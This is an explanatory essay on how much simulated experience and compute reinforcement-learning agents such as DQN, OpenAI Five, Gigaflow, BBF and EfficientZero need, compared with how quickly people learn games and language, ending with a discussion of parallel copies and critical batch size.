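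DeepMind's DQN was the first program to learn a wide range of Atari games from the screen image alone. It saw 200 million frames of each game, which is 38.6 days of play at 60 frames per second. (Dorner's paper gives "38.6 hours", but the division gives days.) A single copy did all the practice at about four times real time, including the time spent learning. DQN stored its past steps and learned from each one about eight times on average, so most of its 3e16 FLOP went into learning rather than acting. An H100 running at peak speed would do that arithmetic in half a minute.

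According to Dorner, the most ambitious Atari projects went from using 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play, five years later. Running times fell despite this increase. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours, or about ten years of play at 7,700 times real time. Dorner also compared the best scores overall with the best scores from agents limited to 200 million frames. The unrestricted scores rose about twice as fast, which suggests that extra experience accounted for roughly half the progress. This estimate is rough because the trend lines rest on few data points.

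AlphaZero's row has an odd feature. A chess game has no fixed length in seconds, so the 5,000 years depend on the assumption that a game takes an hour. AlphaZero played much faster than that, at about 0.04 seconds per move. Its compute went into thinking. Before each move it searched through possible continuations and ran its network 800 times, at roughly 3e9 FLOP per run. With 80 moves per game, 44 million games need about 8e21 FLOP, which is a little over half of what 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs could do in nine hours. (Those chips worked with whole numbers, so "FLOP" is a loose term here.)

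The compute used per year of experience therefore varies widely between agents. OpenAI Five used several hundred times as much compute per year of experience as Gigaflow, mainly because its network was 26 times larger, ran separately for each of five characters and acted more than twice as often.

### The 45,000 years of OpenAI Five

OpenAI put its Dota 2 agent's total experience at 45,000 years. Multiplying figures from the training records in Berner and colleagues gives between 29,000 and 94,000 years. Before it met the world champions, the agent went through about 220,000 training rounds of 32 updates each, and each update used between 1 and 3 million steps of 0.133 seconds. The range is wide because the batch size kept changing, and it includes some repeated steps because the system sometimes reused data.

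One petaFLOP/s-day is 1e15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, so the compute figure of 770 petaFLOP/s-days is 6.7e22 FLOP. It covers only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost in dollars. The GPUs that chose actions and the CPUs that ran the games each accounted for about another 30 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent went to machines for coordination and testing.

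Much of the Dota 2 agent's total training went into adapting to changes made during the project. Over ten months, the game's developers released new versions, and OpenAI's engineers enlarged the network and gave the agent new information and new actions. The engineers handled more than twenty such changes without restarting training, using a method they called surgery. When they widened a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming connections but set their outgoing connections to zero, so the enlarged network at first behaved exactly like the old one and could gradually learn to use the new units.

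Berner and colleagues then trained a second agent from scratch, using only the final design. This run, called Rerun, took two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days, a fifth of the original compute. By the same arithmetic as above, it used about 7,400 years of experience. The new agent won over 98 per cent of its games against the original and was still improving when they stopped training it.

The number of copies running at once can also be estimated for Rerun. Its 7,400 years of play took about 55 days, which is 49,000 times real time across all games. Each game ran at half real-time speed, so about 100,000 teams had to be playing at any moment, or 49,000 games if the system learned from both sides. Rerun had 51,200 CPUs for the games, which is consistent with one game per CPU.

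Developing OpenAI Five took 45,000 years of experience, but 7,400 is a closer estimate of what the final training method needed. Most published figures cover only the final method and leave out failed attempts and small trial runs. Gigaflow's $8,000 surely leaves them out too.

### How outsiders estimated XLand's compute

XLand is DeepMind's 2021 system for training agents on a huge variety of small 3D games. A program generates a landscape, some objects and a goal for each player, such as standing near a purple cube or keeping another player in sight. Training favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by learning from the best agent of the previous one.

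DeepMind gave no total for compute, but one public estimate puts it at about 4e20 FLOP for each final agent. Each agent trained on eight of Google's third-generation TPUs, at an assumed combined speed of about 1e14 operations per second. The system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, so each step took about 2e9 operations, and each final agent trained for 200 billion steps. A game of 900 steps lasts about two minutes, or 7.5 steps per second, so 200 billion steps amount to about 850 years of experience.

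DeepMind's statement that 100 million steps took 30 minutes provides a partial check on the speed. At that rate, 200 billion steps would take 42 days, compared with 46 days at 50,000 steps per second.

The FLOP estimate is much weaker. One third-generation TPU can do about 1.2e14 operations per second at peak, so eight of them could have done almost ten times as much as the estimate assumed. That would raise the figure for one agent to about 4e21 FLOP, but training programs rarely get near peak speed. It is also unclear from DeepMind's numbers whether a final agent trained for 120 billion or 200 billion steps.

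The largest uncertainty is how many agents to count. DeepMind trained a population in each generation, and the outside estimators found no figure for its size. Counting ten agents instead of one would multiply the total by ten, and including the earlier generations might multiply it by another three or four. Estimates of XLand's training compute therefore range from about 2e20 to more than 1e23 FLOP, although estimates for one final agent differ by only a factor of about 17.

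### What the experience bought

Gigaflow provides the clearest record of the effects of extra practice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the agent at several stages of training, each time on a highway where an obstruction forces multiple lanes to merge into one. The years below are calculated at 0.3 seconds per step.

| Steps of training | Years of driving | Behaviour at the merge |
|---|---|---|
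| 100 million | 1 | leaves the lane and crashes |
| 1 billion | 10 | drives forward and avoids collisions, but can't merge across several lanes |
| 5 billion | 48 | merges, but usually fails from the far left lane |
| 10 billion | 95 | sometimes merges from the far left lane |
| 100 billion | 950 | always succeeds |

A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merge without lights, took the full trillion steps. The agent learned ordinary driving in the first 1 per cent of its experience and spent the other 99 per cent learning to handle rare and awkward situations. An agent that learns by random trial and error has to meet such a situation many times before it finds out which actions help, and most driving contains nothing to learn from.

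In its own simulator, the finished agent went an average of 17.5 years, or 3 million kilometres, between incidents. It drove among copies of itself that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had set to prefer safety, and with less random disturbance than during training, so this figure is not comparable with the average of about 829,000 kilometres that American drivers travel per crash reported to the police. The outside benchmarks are better evidence. In one, based on recorded traffic from the driving company Waymo, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and the developers judged that it could have avoided only five of those collisions.

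Other groups have had mixed results with the method. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with an open simulator, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The agents did not perform as well as Gigaflow's. This suggests that copying the general approach isn't enough, though it doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the project made major changes to the training process.

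Wu and colleagues' TerraZero agent scored 94.19 on a benchmark of recorded city driving, beating Gigaflow's 93.8. It used a network of 3.5 million parameters and 16 A100 GPUs. They replaced Gigaflow's eight artificial maps with real ones and added construction sites, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. They list Gigaflow's speed as 530,000 steps per second on eight GPUs, less than half the rate that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report. At the lower speed, a trillion steps would take 22 days.

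In competitive games, much of the experience and compute also went into training better opponents. An agent that plays against itself always has a rival of about its own strength, so the practice gets harder as the agent improves. But the agent can learn to beat only its latest version and forget how to counter older strategies. OpenAI Five therefore played 20 per cent of its games against earlier versions of itself. AlphaStar trained in a league where some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. These opponents had to be trained too, and the league produced almost 900 different players in 44 days.

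OpenAI's robot hand spent its 13,000 years of experience practising in many versions of a simulation. A simulated hand never behaves exactly like a real one, so an agent that practises in one fixed simulation may learn habits that fail on the real machine. OpenAI's system started with a single version and widened the range of conditions whenever the agent did well enough, varying such things as the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers and the strength of gravity. The agent learned a policy that adjusted to whichever hand it was controlling. On the real hand, it solved 60 per cent of the easier scrambles and 20 per cent of the hardest. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the agent spent all its training on handling the cube.

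AdA, DeepMind's 2023 successor to the XLand agents, learned how to learn by practising on an enormous number of varied tasks. It played each new task several times in a row and could remember its earlier attempts. Training rewarded it for doing better on later attempts, which encouraged it to try things out first and then use what worked. After training, it could master unfamiliar 3D tasks within minutes, about as fast as human players, without changing its parameters. It could adapt this quickly only because of its earlier practice.

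### A drawer in nine hours

Most robot projects now start with a network that has already been trained. Shi and colleagues wanted a model to open a drawer with a particular robot arm. They started with π0.5, a large model that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers had trained it on recordings of people steering robots.

They first recorded 20 successful attempts by a person controlling the real arm. A program called MimicGen turned recordings like these into 1,000 simulated demonstrations by adapting them to new starting positions. The model learned to imitate both sets. It then practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while still being trained to imitate the real recordings so that it wouldn't adapt too closely to the simulation.

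| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Building the simulator, shared by four tasks | about one working day for a person |
| Recording 200 real demonstrations, for comparison | about two working days for a person |
| Generating simulated demonstrations | 1.5 hours on a consumer GPU |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.43 hours on two H100s |

At the rate in the table, recording 20 demonstrations would take a person about a fifth of a working day. Building the simulator took more work, but the other three tasks used it too.

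After the practice stage, the model opened the real drawer in 65 per cent of attempts. It never succeeded when trained on the 20 real recordings alone, and succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts when simulated demonstrations were added. It also did better with the practice stage than when trained on 200 real recordings without simulation. Each percentage comes from only 20 attempts, in two sessions with one trained network, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Across all four tasks, which also included pushing a cube and placing an object in a bowl, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent with real recordings to 66 per cent with the full method.

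The amount of practice was tiny for this field. The generated demonstrations and the practice together totaled about 160,000 steps, which Gigaflow runs in less than a seventh of a second. The drawer run averaged fewer than five steps per second of wall-clock time. Its two GPUs could have done at most 7e19 FLOP, about the same as the upper estimate for Gigaflow's network over a trillion steps. With the same compute, a large network can take far fewer steps, so it needs to have most of its skill before practice starts.

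Shi and colleagues tested skipping the first imitation stage and going straight to reinforcement learning on the task of placing an object in a bowl. After several million steps, the model had still not learned the task, because it succeeded too rarely to learn from the rewards.

Driving research has run into the same problem. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents Gigapixel, a simulator that draws what each car's cameras would see and still reaches 50,000 agent-steps per second on one GPU. Even at that speed, which is fast for images, direct self-play with a large vision network was impractical because each decision and update took too much compute. The agent was instead trained with a form of DAgger, in which the learner drives and a teacher supplies the action it should have taken at each step, so the learner doesn't have to find that action by trial and error.

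### Starting from human recordings

VPT (Video PreTraining) is OpenAI's 2022 attempt to train an agent to play Minecraft using online videos. A video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a network that infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than deciding what to do next, because the result is already visible. For example, if a tree trunk cracks in the next frames, the player was holding down the attack button.

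That network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, or eight years of play. OpenAI trained a second network, with half a billion parameters, to predict each action from the earlier frames alone. Training took about nine days on 720 GPUs. The second network could chop down trees, turn logs into planks and build a crafting table, but it mostly could not complete long sequences of steps.

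The agent then trained further with reinforcement learning. It played 1.4 million ten-minute games, 27 years in total, and got rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Making the pickaxe requires a long chain of tools, each needed to gather materials for the next. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation network kept the agent from forgetting skills it wasn't using yet. By the end it made the pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of games. An agent that started from a random network with the same rewards learned almost nothing and couldn't even collect logs reliably. Random key presses almost never attack one tree for long enough to get a log.

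AlphaStar faced a similar obstacle in StarCraft II, a war game in which a player gathers resources, builds bases and commands armies at the same time. A random player makes so many poor choices at once that it hardly ever finds a sensible strategy. DeepMind therefore trained the first version to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18 years of play at around ten minutes per game. Imitation alone took AlphaStar above 84 per cent of ranked players, and the league took it above 99.8 per cent. In later training, the agent received a penalty for straying far from the imitation network, and in some games it had to follow an opening taken from a human recording.

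AlphaZero started from random play and used no human games. Chess suits this approach better than StarCraft does. A chess player has about 35 legal moves each turn, both sides see the whole board, and even a game between two random players often produces a winner. AlphaZero also had the exact rules, which let it look ahead before each move. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone, so the network always had something to learn from. In StarCraft, a player can't see most of what the opponent is doing and has no comparable way to look ahead.

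For board games, recordings of human play turned out to be unnecessary and perhaps a hindrance. The first version of AlphaGo learned from human games of Go before it played against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a copy of the new network on human games. This copy predicted human moves better than the self-taught network but played worse.

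OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a complicated real-time game, entirely from self-play, without human recordings. People still helped by rewarding smaller achievements, which gave it early feedback on its progress, and by writing rules for which items to buy. It also used far more experience than a single AlphaStar agent.

A small amount of human data can improve agents trained mainly by self-play. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared driving agents trained by self-play alone with agents also trained to stay close to a short recording of human driving. With 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent in one of its tests. Adding three hours helped less, cutting the rate to 21.8 per cent. Using more maps had a larger effect than either amount of human data, as self-play alone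 on 1,000 maps lowered the rate to 5.8 per cent.

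## How much less experience do people need, and has the gap closed?

People can play a new Atari game competently after a few minutes, while the first deep-learning agents needed hundreds of hours. Since 2021, the best agents have matched a professional game tester on average across a standard set of 26 games, after the same two hours of practice. They still fail at some of those games, and they need a lot of computation to learn that much in two hours of play. The comparison also doesn't account for what the tester had learned before practicing.

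### Learning a game in fifteen minutes

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four Atari games they had never played. The players knew only which keys they could use, and had to play for at least 15 minutes. The researchers compared the players' scores with those of DDQN, an improved version of DQN, after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play.

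Seventy-one people played Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, and 18 or 19 played each of the other three games. They did better than random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes, they had passed DDQN's score after 115 hours in all four games, and in Frostbite and Venture they also passed its score after 920 hours. In three of the games, people reached the level of DeepMind's professional tester within 15 minutes. These results slightly overstate how well people did, because they track each player's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average.

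*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that two of its researchers tried Frostbite after watching a two-minute video of expert play. They scored 3,520 and 4,060 after about five minutes of practice, and both had passed 6,700 within 20 minutes. The tester averaged 4,335 after two hours of practice. An improved DQN was barely better than random after two hours and took 231 hours to reach 46 per cent of the tester's score.

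The gap is just as wide in simpler games. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues had 300 people play 90 Atari-style games, and people generally completed a game within 1,000 actions. They measured learning efficiency by combining the share of levels a player completed with the number of steps taken. DDQN was less than a hundredth as efficient as people in 67 of the games, and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient in 22. Part of this difference comes from DDQN's design, because it still acts at random during its first thousand steps, and most people have finished by then.

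### The two-hour test

Researchers now measure sample efficiency mainly with a test called Atari 100k, which dates from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. At four frames per step, that is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, about as long as the tester practised. The usual score is

*(agent's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)*

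so 0 means random play and 1 means the tester's level.

SimPLe, the agent in the 2019 paper, learned to predict each game's video and practised inside its own predictions. It learned faster than two standard agents in nearly every game, but its median score was only 0.14.

### Getting more out of each step

Agents in the DQN family estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. To improve an estimate, the training program compares it with the reward received plus the estimate for the next situation. This comparison works on old records as well as new ones, so DQN could reuse its stored steps.

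The replay ratio is the number of network updates per environment step. DQN made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. BBF, the agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), makes eight updates per step. Each update uses 32 stored steps, so BBF trains on each step about 256 times, compared with eight times for DQN.

So much repetition usually makes the network fit its earliest experiences too closely and learn poorly from later ones. BBF therefore resets the network every 40,000 updates, returning the final layers to random values and moving the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps the stored steps, so the network can relearn the game from a larger record than it had before.

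BBF's network is also much larger than DQN's. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as the most important of BBF's changes, followed by the extra updates and the resets. But when Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of SR-SPR, the agent BBF builds on, without BBF's other changes, its performance collapsed.

The game score also gives an agent little to learn from, because many steps bring no points. BBF's neural network compresses each screen into a list of numbers, called a representation. BBF therefore trains the network to predict the representations it will produce for the next few screens, which gives it something to learn from at every step.

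EfficientZero, from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, goes further and plans with its predictions. It builds on MuZero and chooses a move as follows:

1. One network compresses the current screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
2. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the rewards along the way.
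3. The agent repeats step 2 for many sequences of actions, spending most of its effort on the promising ones.
4. It picks an action that did well in this search, and later trains its network to choose such actions without searching.

Unlike AlphaZero, EfficientZero is not given the rules, so it has to learn how the game works from two hours of play. MuZero, which learns its model only from rewards and the results of its searches, averaged just 0.56 on this test.

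Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero by making three changes to MuZero. First, they trained the model so that its predicted hidden state matches the one computed from the real next screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. Second, they had it predict the total reward over several steps, because it is easier to predict that a player will miss the ball in Pong than to predict the exact frame. Third, because older games were played by a weaker version of the agent, EfficientZero uses fewer of their recorded rewards and runs a new search to estimate the rest. Removing the first change cut the average score from 1.94 to 0.88, while removing either of the others cut it to about 1.5.

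### Level on average, far behind on some games

EfficientZero beat the human tester in only 14 of the 26 games, and its median score was 1.09. Its average was 1.94, almost twice the tester's level, but more than a quarter of that came from Breakout, where it scored 14 times the tester's level.

In Frostbite, which requires planning many steps ahead, EfficientZero scored 296 after 111 minutes. The two researchers scored more than ten times as much after five minutes. SPR, an older agent that doesn't plan, scored 1,822, so planning with a learned model isn't always an advantage.

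BBF reached human level without planning. Schwarzer and colleagues report that its average score over the middle half of all runs, which leaves out extreme results such as EfficientZero's in Breakout, was above 1. They also tested BBF on 29 Atari games outside the standard set. Those games were harder, but in both sets BBF with two hours of play roughly matched DQN with 500 times as much. They noted that no agent had reached human level in all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

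Reaching human level in every game takes much more experience. Agent57, the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a larger Atari set, needed nearly 80 billion frames, or 42 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* presents MEME, which cut this by a factor of 200 to about 400 million frames, or 77 days, still nearly a thousand times as long as the tester practised.

Progress on the typical game was fast. Dorner estimated that sample efficiency on Atari doubled every 10 to 18 months in the years after DQN. Less than seven years later, EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with 1/500 of the data, which implies a doubling about every nine months.

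Some later work has reduced running time instead. *SpeedyZero* spreads EfficientZero's work over many machines. It reports about the same sample efficiency and a 14.5-fold speed-up, which the project's web page describes as the maximum. It reached human level in 35 minutes with 300,000 samples. If a sample is one step, that is 5.6 hours of play, about three times the two-hour allowance, completed at nearly ten times real time.

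### Saving experience by spending compute

Sample-efficient agents need less experience because they do more computation on each step. The table uses running times that Schwarzer and colleagues report for a single game, with 111 minutes of play in each case. The IRIS agent practises inside a learned world model.

| Agent | Hardware | Running time | GPU-hours | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
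| BBF | half an A100 | 10 hours | 5 | 0.19 |
| SR-SPR, 16 updates per step | a quarter of an A100 | 24 hours | 6 | 0.08 |
| EfficientZero | four GPUs and 512 CPU cores | 8.5 hours | 34 | 0.22 |
| IRIS | half an A100 | one week | 84 | 0.01 |

All four agents took longer to train than the game takes to play at normal speed. The emulator can run far faster than normal speed, but it spends most of its time waiting for the network.

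BBF's five GPU-hours could supply at most about 6e18 FLOP, but training probably used much less. A rough layer-by-layer count gives about 1.7e9 FLOP for one pass through the network. Going over every step 256 times brings the total to between 1e17 and 5e17 FLOP. The table compares this with the totals for DQN and Gigaflow, which used far more experience.

| Agent | Environment steps | FLOP per step | Total FLOP |
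|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, one Atari game | 50 million | 6e8 | 3e16 |
| BBF, one Atari game | 100,000 | 1e12 to 5e12 | 1e17 to 5e17 |
| Gigaflow, driving | 1 trillion | 2e7 to 6e7 | 2e19 to 6e19 |

Compute per Atari frame is a quarter of compute per step, or about 1.5e8 FLOP for DQN and 3e11 to 1e12 FLOP for BBF. BBF therefore needed 1/500 as much play as DQN but 3 to 17 times as much compute. BBF's learning factor is at least 770, compared with about 33 for DQN and perhaps 1.6 for Gigaflow.

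The reduction in experience also looks smaller if repeated training on stored steps counts as practice. BBF trained on stored steps about 26 million times in total and DQN about 400 million times, a 16-fold difference, compared with 500-fold when repeats aren't counted. It is also unclear whether to count the many possible futures that EfficientZero simulates for every real move. People rehearse in their heads too, but nobody knows how much of that to count.

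Further gains in sample efficiency take much more compute. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network and averaged their estimates to reduce errors. With two updates per step, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times the compute. A single network of similar total size used 14 times as much compute as BBF and scored only 0.72. Schwarzer and colleagues raised BBF's score above 1 by going from two updates per step to eight, which takes about four times the compute, so extra updates look like the better use of compute up to eight per step. Feigenbaum and colleagues didn't test their method with eight.

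An agent learning on a real machine has less time for heavy computation, because the machine can't pause while the agent computes. In 2025, game programmer John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, demonstrated agents learning Atari games on a physical console, with a camera watching the screen and motors moving the joystick. BBF in its standard form would have to run about five times faster to keep up with the console.

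### When a fast, rough simulator is cheaper

The opposing view is that sample efficiency hardly matters when a simulator can generate experience very quickly. The 256-core machine from the EnvPool tests could simulate DQN's 200 million frames in about three minutes, although the learning would take longer. BBF takes ten hours to learn from two hours of play.

Agents trained on much more experience have also scored higher. MuZero reached a median score of 7.31 after 200 million frames, according to Dorner, compared with 1.09 for EfficientZero after 400,000 frames (about two hours of play), though on a different set of games. There is little reason to stop training after two hours of play if the aim is the best possible Atari player.

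Whether BBF or DQN is cheaper depends on the price of an hour of simulated play. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the household-robot project's bill, BBF costs $10 per game. DQN's computation would cost well under a dollar on a modern chip, but DQN needs about 920 more hours of play to reach a similar level. The two methods cost about the same when an hour of play costs one cent.

Atari costs far less than that. So did DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game worlds, for which Dorner cites a cost of $25 per billion frames in 2019, or about half a cent per hour at 60 frames per second. The household simulator costs far more, at a little over $2 per simulated hour, and an hour with a real person or robot costs more still. At $2 an hour, DQN's 925 hours would cost about $1,850, while BBF's two hours would cost $4 plus $10 of computation. This assumes that both agents would learn household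 tasks as efficiently as they learn Atari games, which nobody has shown.

A rough simulator is worth using only if the skills learned in it carry over to the real task. Atari avoids this problem because the emulator is the game itself. For a robot, the extra practice needed, such as the robot hand's 13,000 years, could cancel out the compute that a rough simulator saves.

### What a player already knows

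In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a small platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed how the game looked or responded but kept its structure. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

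| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| original | 1.8 minutes |
| ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 minutes |
| objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| similar platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| plain blocks everywhere, so real objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes |
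| all visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

Knowing what a key is for helped players less than the general expectation that distinct objects are worth investigating. When every clue was hidden, players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original game. Many gave up, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute figure may understate the difficulty.

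This game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, while the agent took about 4 million, whether or not the objects looked familiar. If hiding every clue also made people 11 times slower in the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 actions, still less than a hundredth of the agent's total. Visual knowledge therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Even players who had every clue hidden still had their understanding of gravity, their skill with arrow keys and an adult's ability to reason about a puzzle.

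*Human Learning in Atari* found that making familiar objects unrecognisable made no clear difference to scores. When the researchers blurred the birds and fish in Frostbite, players averaged 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 normally, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, players could still recognise the ice, water and igloo, and knowing about real birds helps little in a game where birds push the player around.

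Instruction made a large difference. People who first read the game's manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, and people who watched someone else play for a minute and a half averaged 1,144. Players who did neither needed about five minutes of practice to score around 1,000. An agent like DQN can't use a manual, so comparing only playing time leaves out one reason people learn faster.

Prior knowledge can also make people do worse. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

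Giving an agent suitable knowledge can close most of the gap. EMPA, the agent that Tsividis and colleagues built for their 90 games, starts with the assumption that games contain types of objects that move, push, destroy or pick up one another. It infers the rules that best explain what it has seen, uses them to plan, and deliberately brings together objects it hasn't yet seen touch. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it often learned faster than they did. But EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of raw images, and it describes rules in the same language the games were written in. Few tasks outside the laboratory would fit an agent's built-in knowledge so well.

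A person's earlier life is also a kind of practice. By the age of 20, someone has been awake for roughly 110,000 hours, about 120 times as long as DQN played a single Atari game. DQN learned each of its 49 games from scratch, for a total of about 45,000 hours, while a person draws on the same 110,000 hours for every game and everything else they do.

Counting a person's whole life as experience changes the Atari comparison much more than the Dota 2 one. OpenAI's final training method for Dota 2 needed 7,400 years of experience, or about 65 million hours, which is nearly 600 times the waking life of a 20-year-old.

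### Does evolution count as training?

Some of what people know may come from evolution rather than from their own experience. Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that two-month-old babies already expect objects to move as connected wholes. The babies could have learned this, though, since a two-month-old who is awake eight hours a day has had nearly 500 hours to watch the world, about half of DQN's playing time. Other animals provide clearer evidence. A foal can stand within hours of birth, too soon to have learned it by long practice.

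The argument for counting evolution as part of human training is that it shaped the brain's wiring, what babies pay attention to, and what feels rewarding or painful. DQN starts with random connections and almost no built-in knowledge beyond a network structure suited to images. On this view, a person's first two hours with a game are like fine-tuning a network that has already had an enormous amount of training. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* accepts that people and DQN face different tasks for this reason, but concludes that machines should also learn to build on earlier knowledge.

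One argument against counting our ancestors' lives as training data is that the genome is too small to hold what an adult knows. It has about 3 billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes, while Cannell estimates that the brain's connection strengths take up around 10 terabytes, or 13,000 times as much. Genes can encode a plan for growing a brain and rules for how it learns, but most of the detail has to come from experience. Each life also contributed very little information to evolution, mainly whether an animal survived and how many offspring it had, so a year of an ancestor's life isn't equivalent to a year of training data.

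Another argument is that AI agents have a counterpart to evolution, the research that went into designing them, which isn't included in their two hours of play either. Researchers designed BBF's learning rules by trying out many variants. In one set of experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues ran each variant 15 times on each of the 26 games, which is about 720 hours of play per variant. BBF's design also builds on a decade of earlier agents. A comparison that adds evolution to the human total should therefore add this research to BBF's.

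Someone who already has a good learning method and wants to know how long a new agent must practise can leave evolution out of the comparison, but it has to be included if the method must still be found. Even then, engineers may find one far faster than natural selection did.

### Words heard and words read

The gap is even wider in language. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text, use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a 13-year-old has heard about 90 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about 300,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard.

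The two learners end up knowing different things. Qwen3's training covers more than a hundred languages, computer code and a large share of recorded human knowledge, while a 13-year-old usually speaks one or two languages and knows much less about most subjects. The child also sees the objects people talk about and can ask questions and get answers, so counting only words leaves out most of the information a child receives.

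Results from the BabyLM contest suggest that a model can learn the basics of a language from far less text. The best entry in the first contest, in 2023, was trained on 100 million words and outperformed some models trained on trillions. The tests mostly covered grammar and language understanding. Its developers trained it on the same text many times, so here too they saved data by using more computation on each word.

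## Can many copies learning at once replace years lived in sequence?

Cannell expects a human-level agent to need about 20 years of experience. In a discussion of his 2022 proposal, he wrote that parallel copies could shorten this roughly a hundredfold without any single copy running faster. A hundred copies running at real-time speed would then finish training in about 73 days.

The network behind VPT, a Minecraft agent, processed eight years of recorded play in nine days, a compression of more than 300 to 1. But those recordings already existed, and the network only had to predict what people had done in them. An agent that learns by practice has to act first, and what it can usefully practise next depends on what it has already learned. Running many copies at once can compress that practice in the same way only if a hundred beginners acting for an hour produce as much learning as one learner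 acting for a hundred hours.

### Why extra copies help, and why the benefit runs out

Each update follows a gradient estimated from limited experience, and luck distorts the estimate. A driving agent may brake correctly and get hit anyway, and an update based on that one crash would teach it not to brake. Averaging over many copies cancels much of the luck.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured how much averaging is worth doing. Their gradient noise scale compares the luck with the lesson:

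*noise scale = variance of the gradient between single samples ÷ squared length of the true gradient*

The noise scale is the variance of the gradient across samples, summed over all the network's parameters and divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If it is 10,000, the noise is as strong as the signal in a batch of 10,000 samples, because averaging divides the variance by the number of samples. Doubling a much smaller batch nearly doubles the progress per update. In a much larger batch, the gradient estimate is already accurate, so samples from more copies improve it little.

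The critical batch size is the amount of experience at which an update makes half as much progress as a noise-free update would. The noise scale predicts it to within about a factor of ten. If *B* is the batch size and *Bcrit* the critical one, the number of updates needed to reach a given skill is

*S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit ÷ B)*

where *Smin* is the number needed with unlimited data per update. Multiplying by *B* gives the total experience:

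*E = Emin × (1 + B ÷ Bcrit)*

Here *Emin* is the least experience that would do, and it equals *Smin × Bcrit*. Combining the two equations gives the trade-off between updates and experience:

*(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1*

At the critical batch size both brackets equal 1, so training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum experience.

For example, a task might need at least 1,000 updates and at least a billion seconds (about thirty years) of experience. Its critical batch size is then a million seconds. In this example, every copy runs at real-time speed and acts for 1,000 seconds before each update, and the updates take no time.

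| Copies | Updates | Total experience | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 35 years | 127 days |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 63 years | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 350 years | 12.7 days |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 3,200 years | 11.7 days |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 makes training 5.5 times faster and uses less than twice as much experience. A further increase from 10,000 to 100,000 saves one day but uses nine times as much experience.

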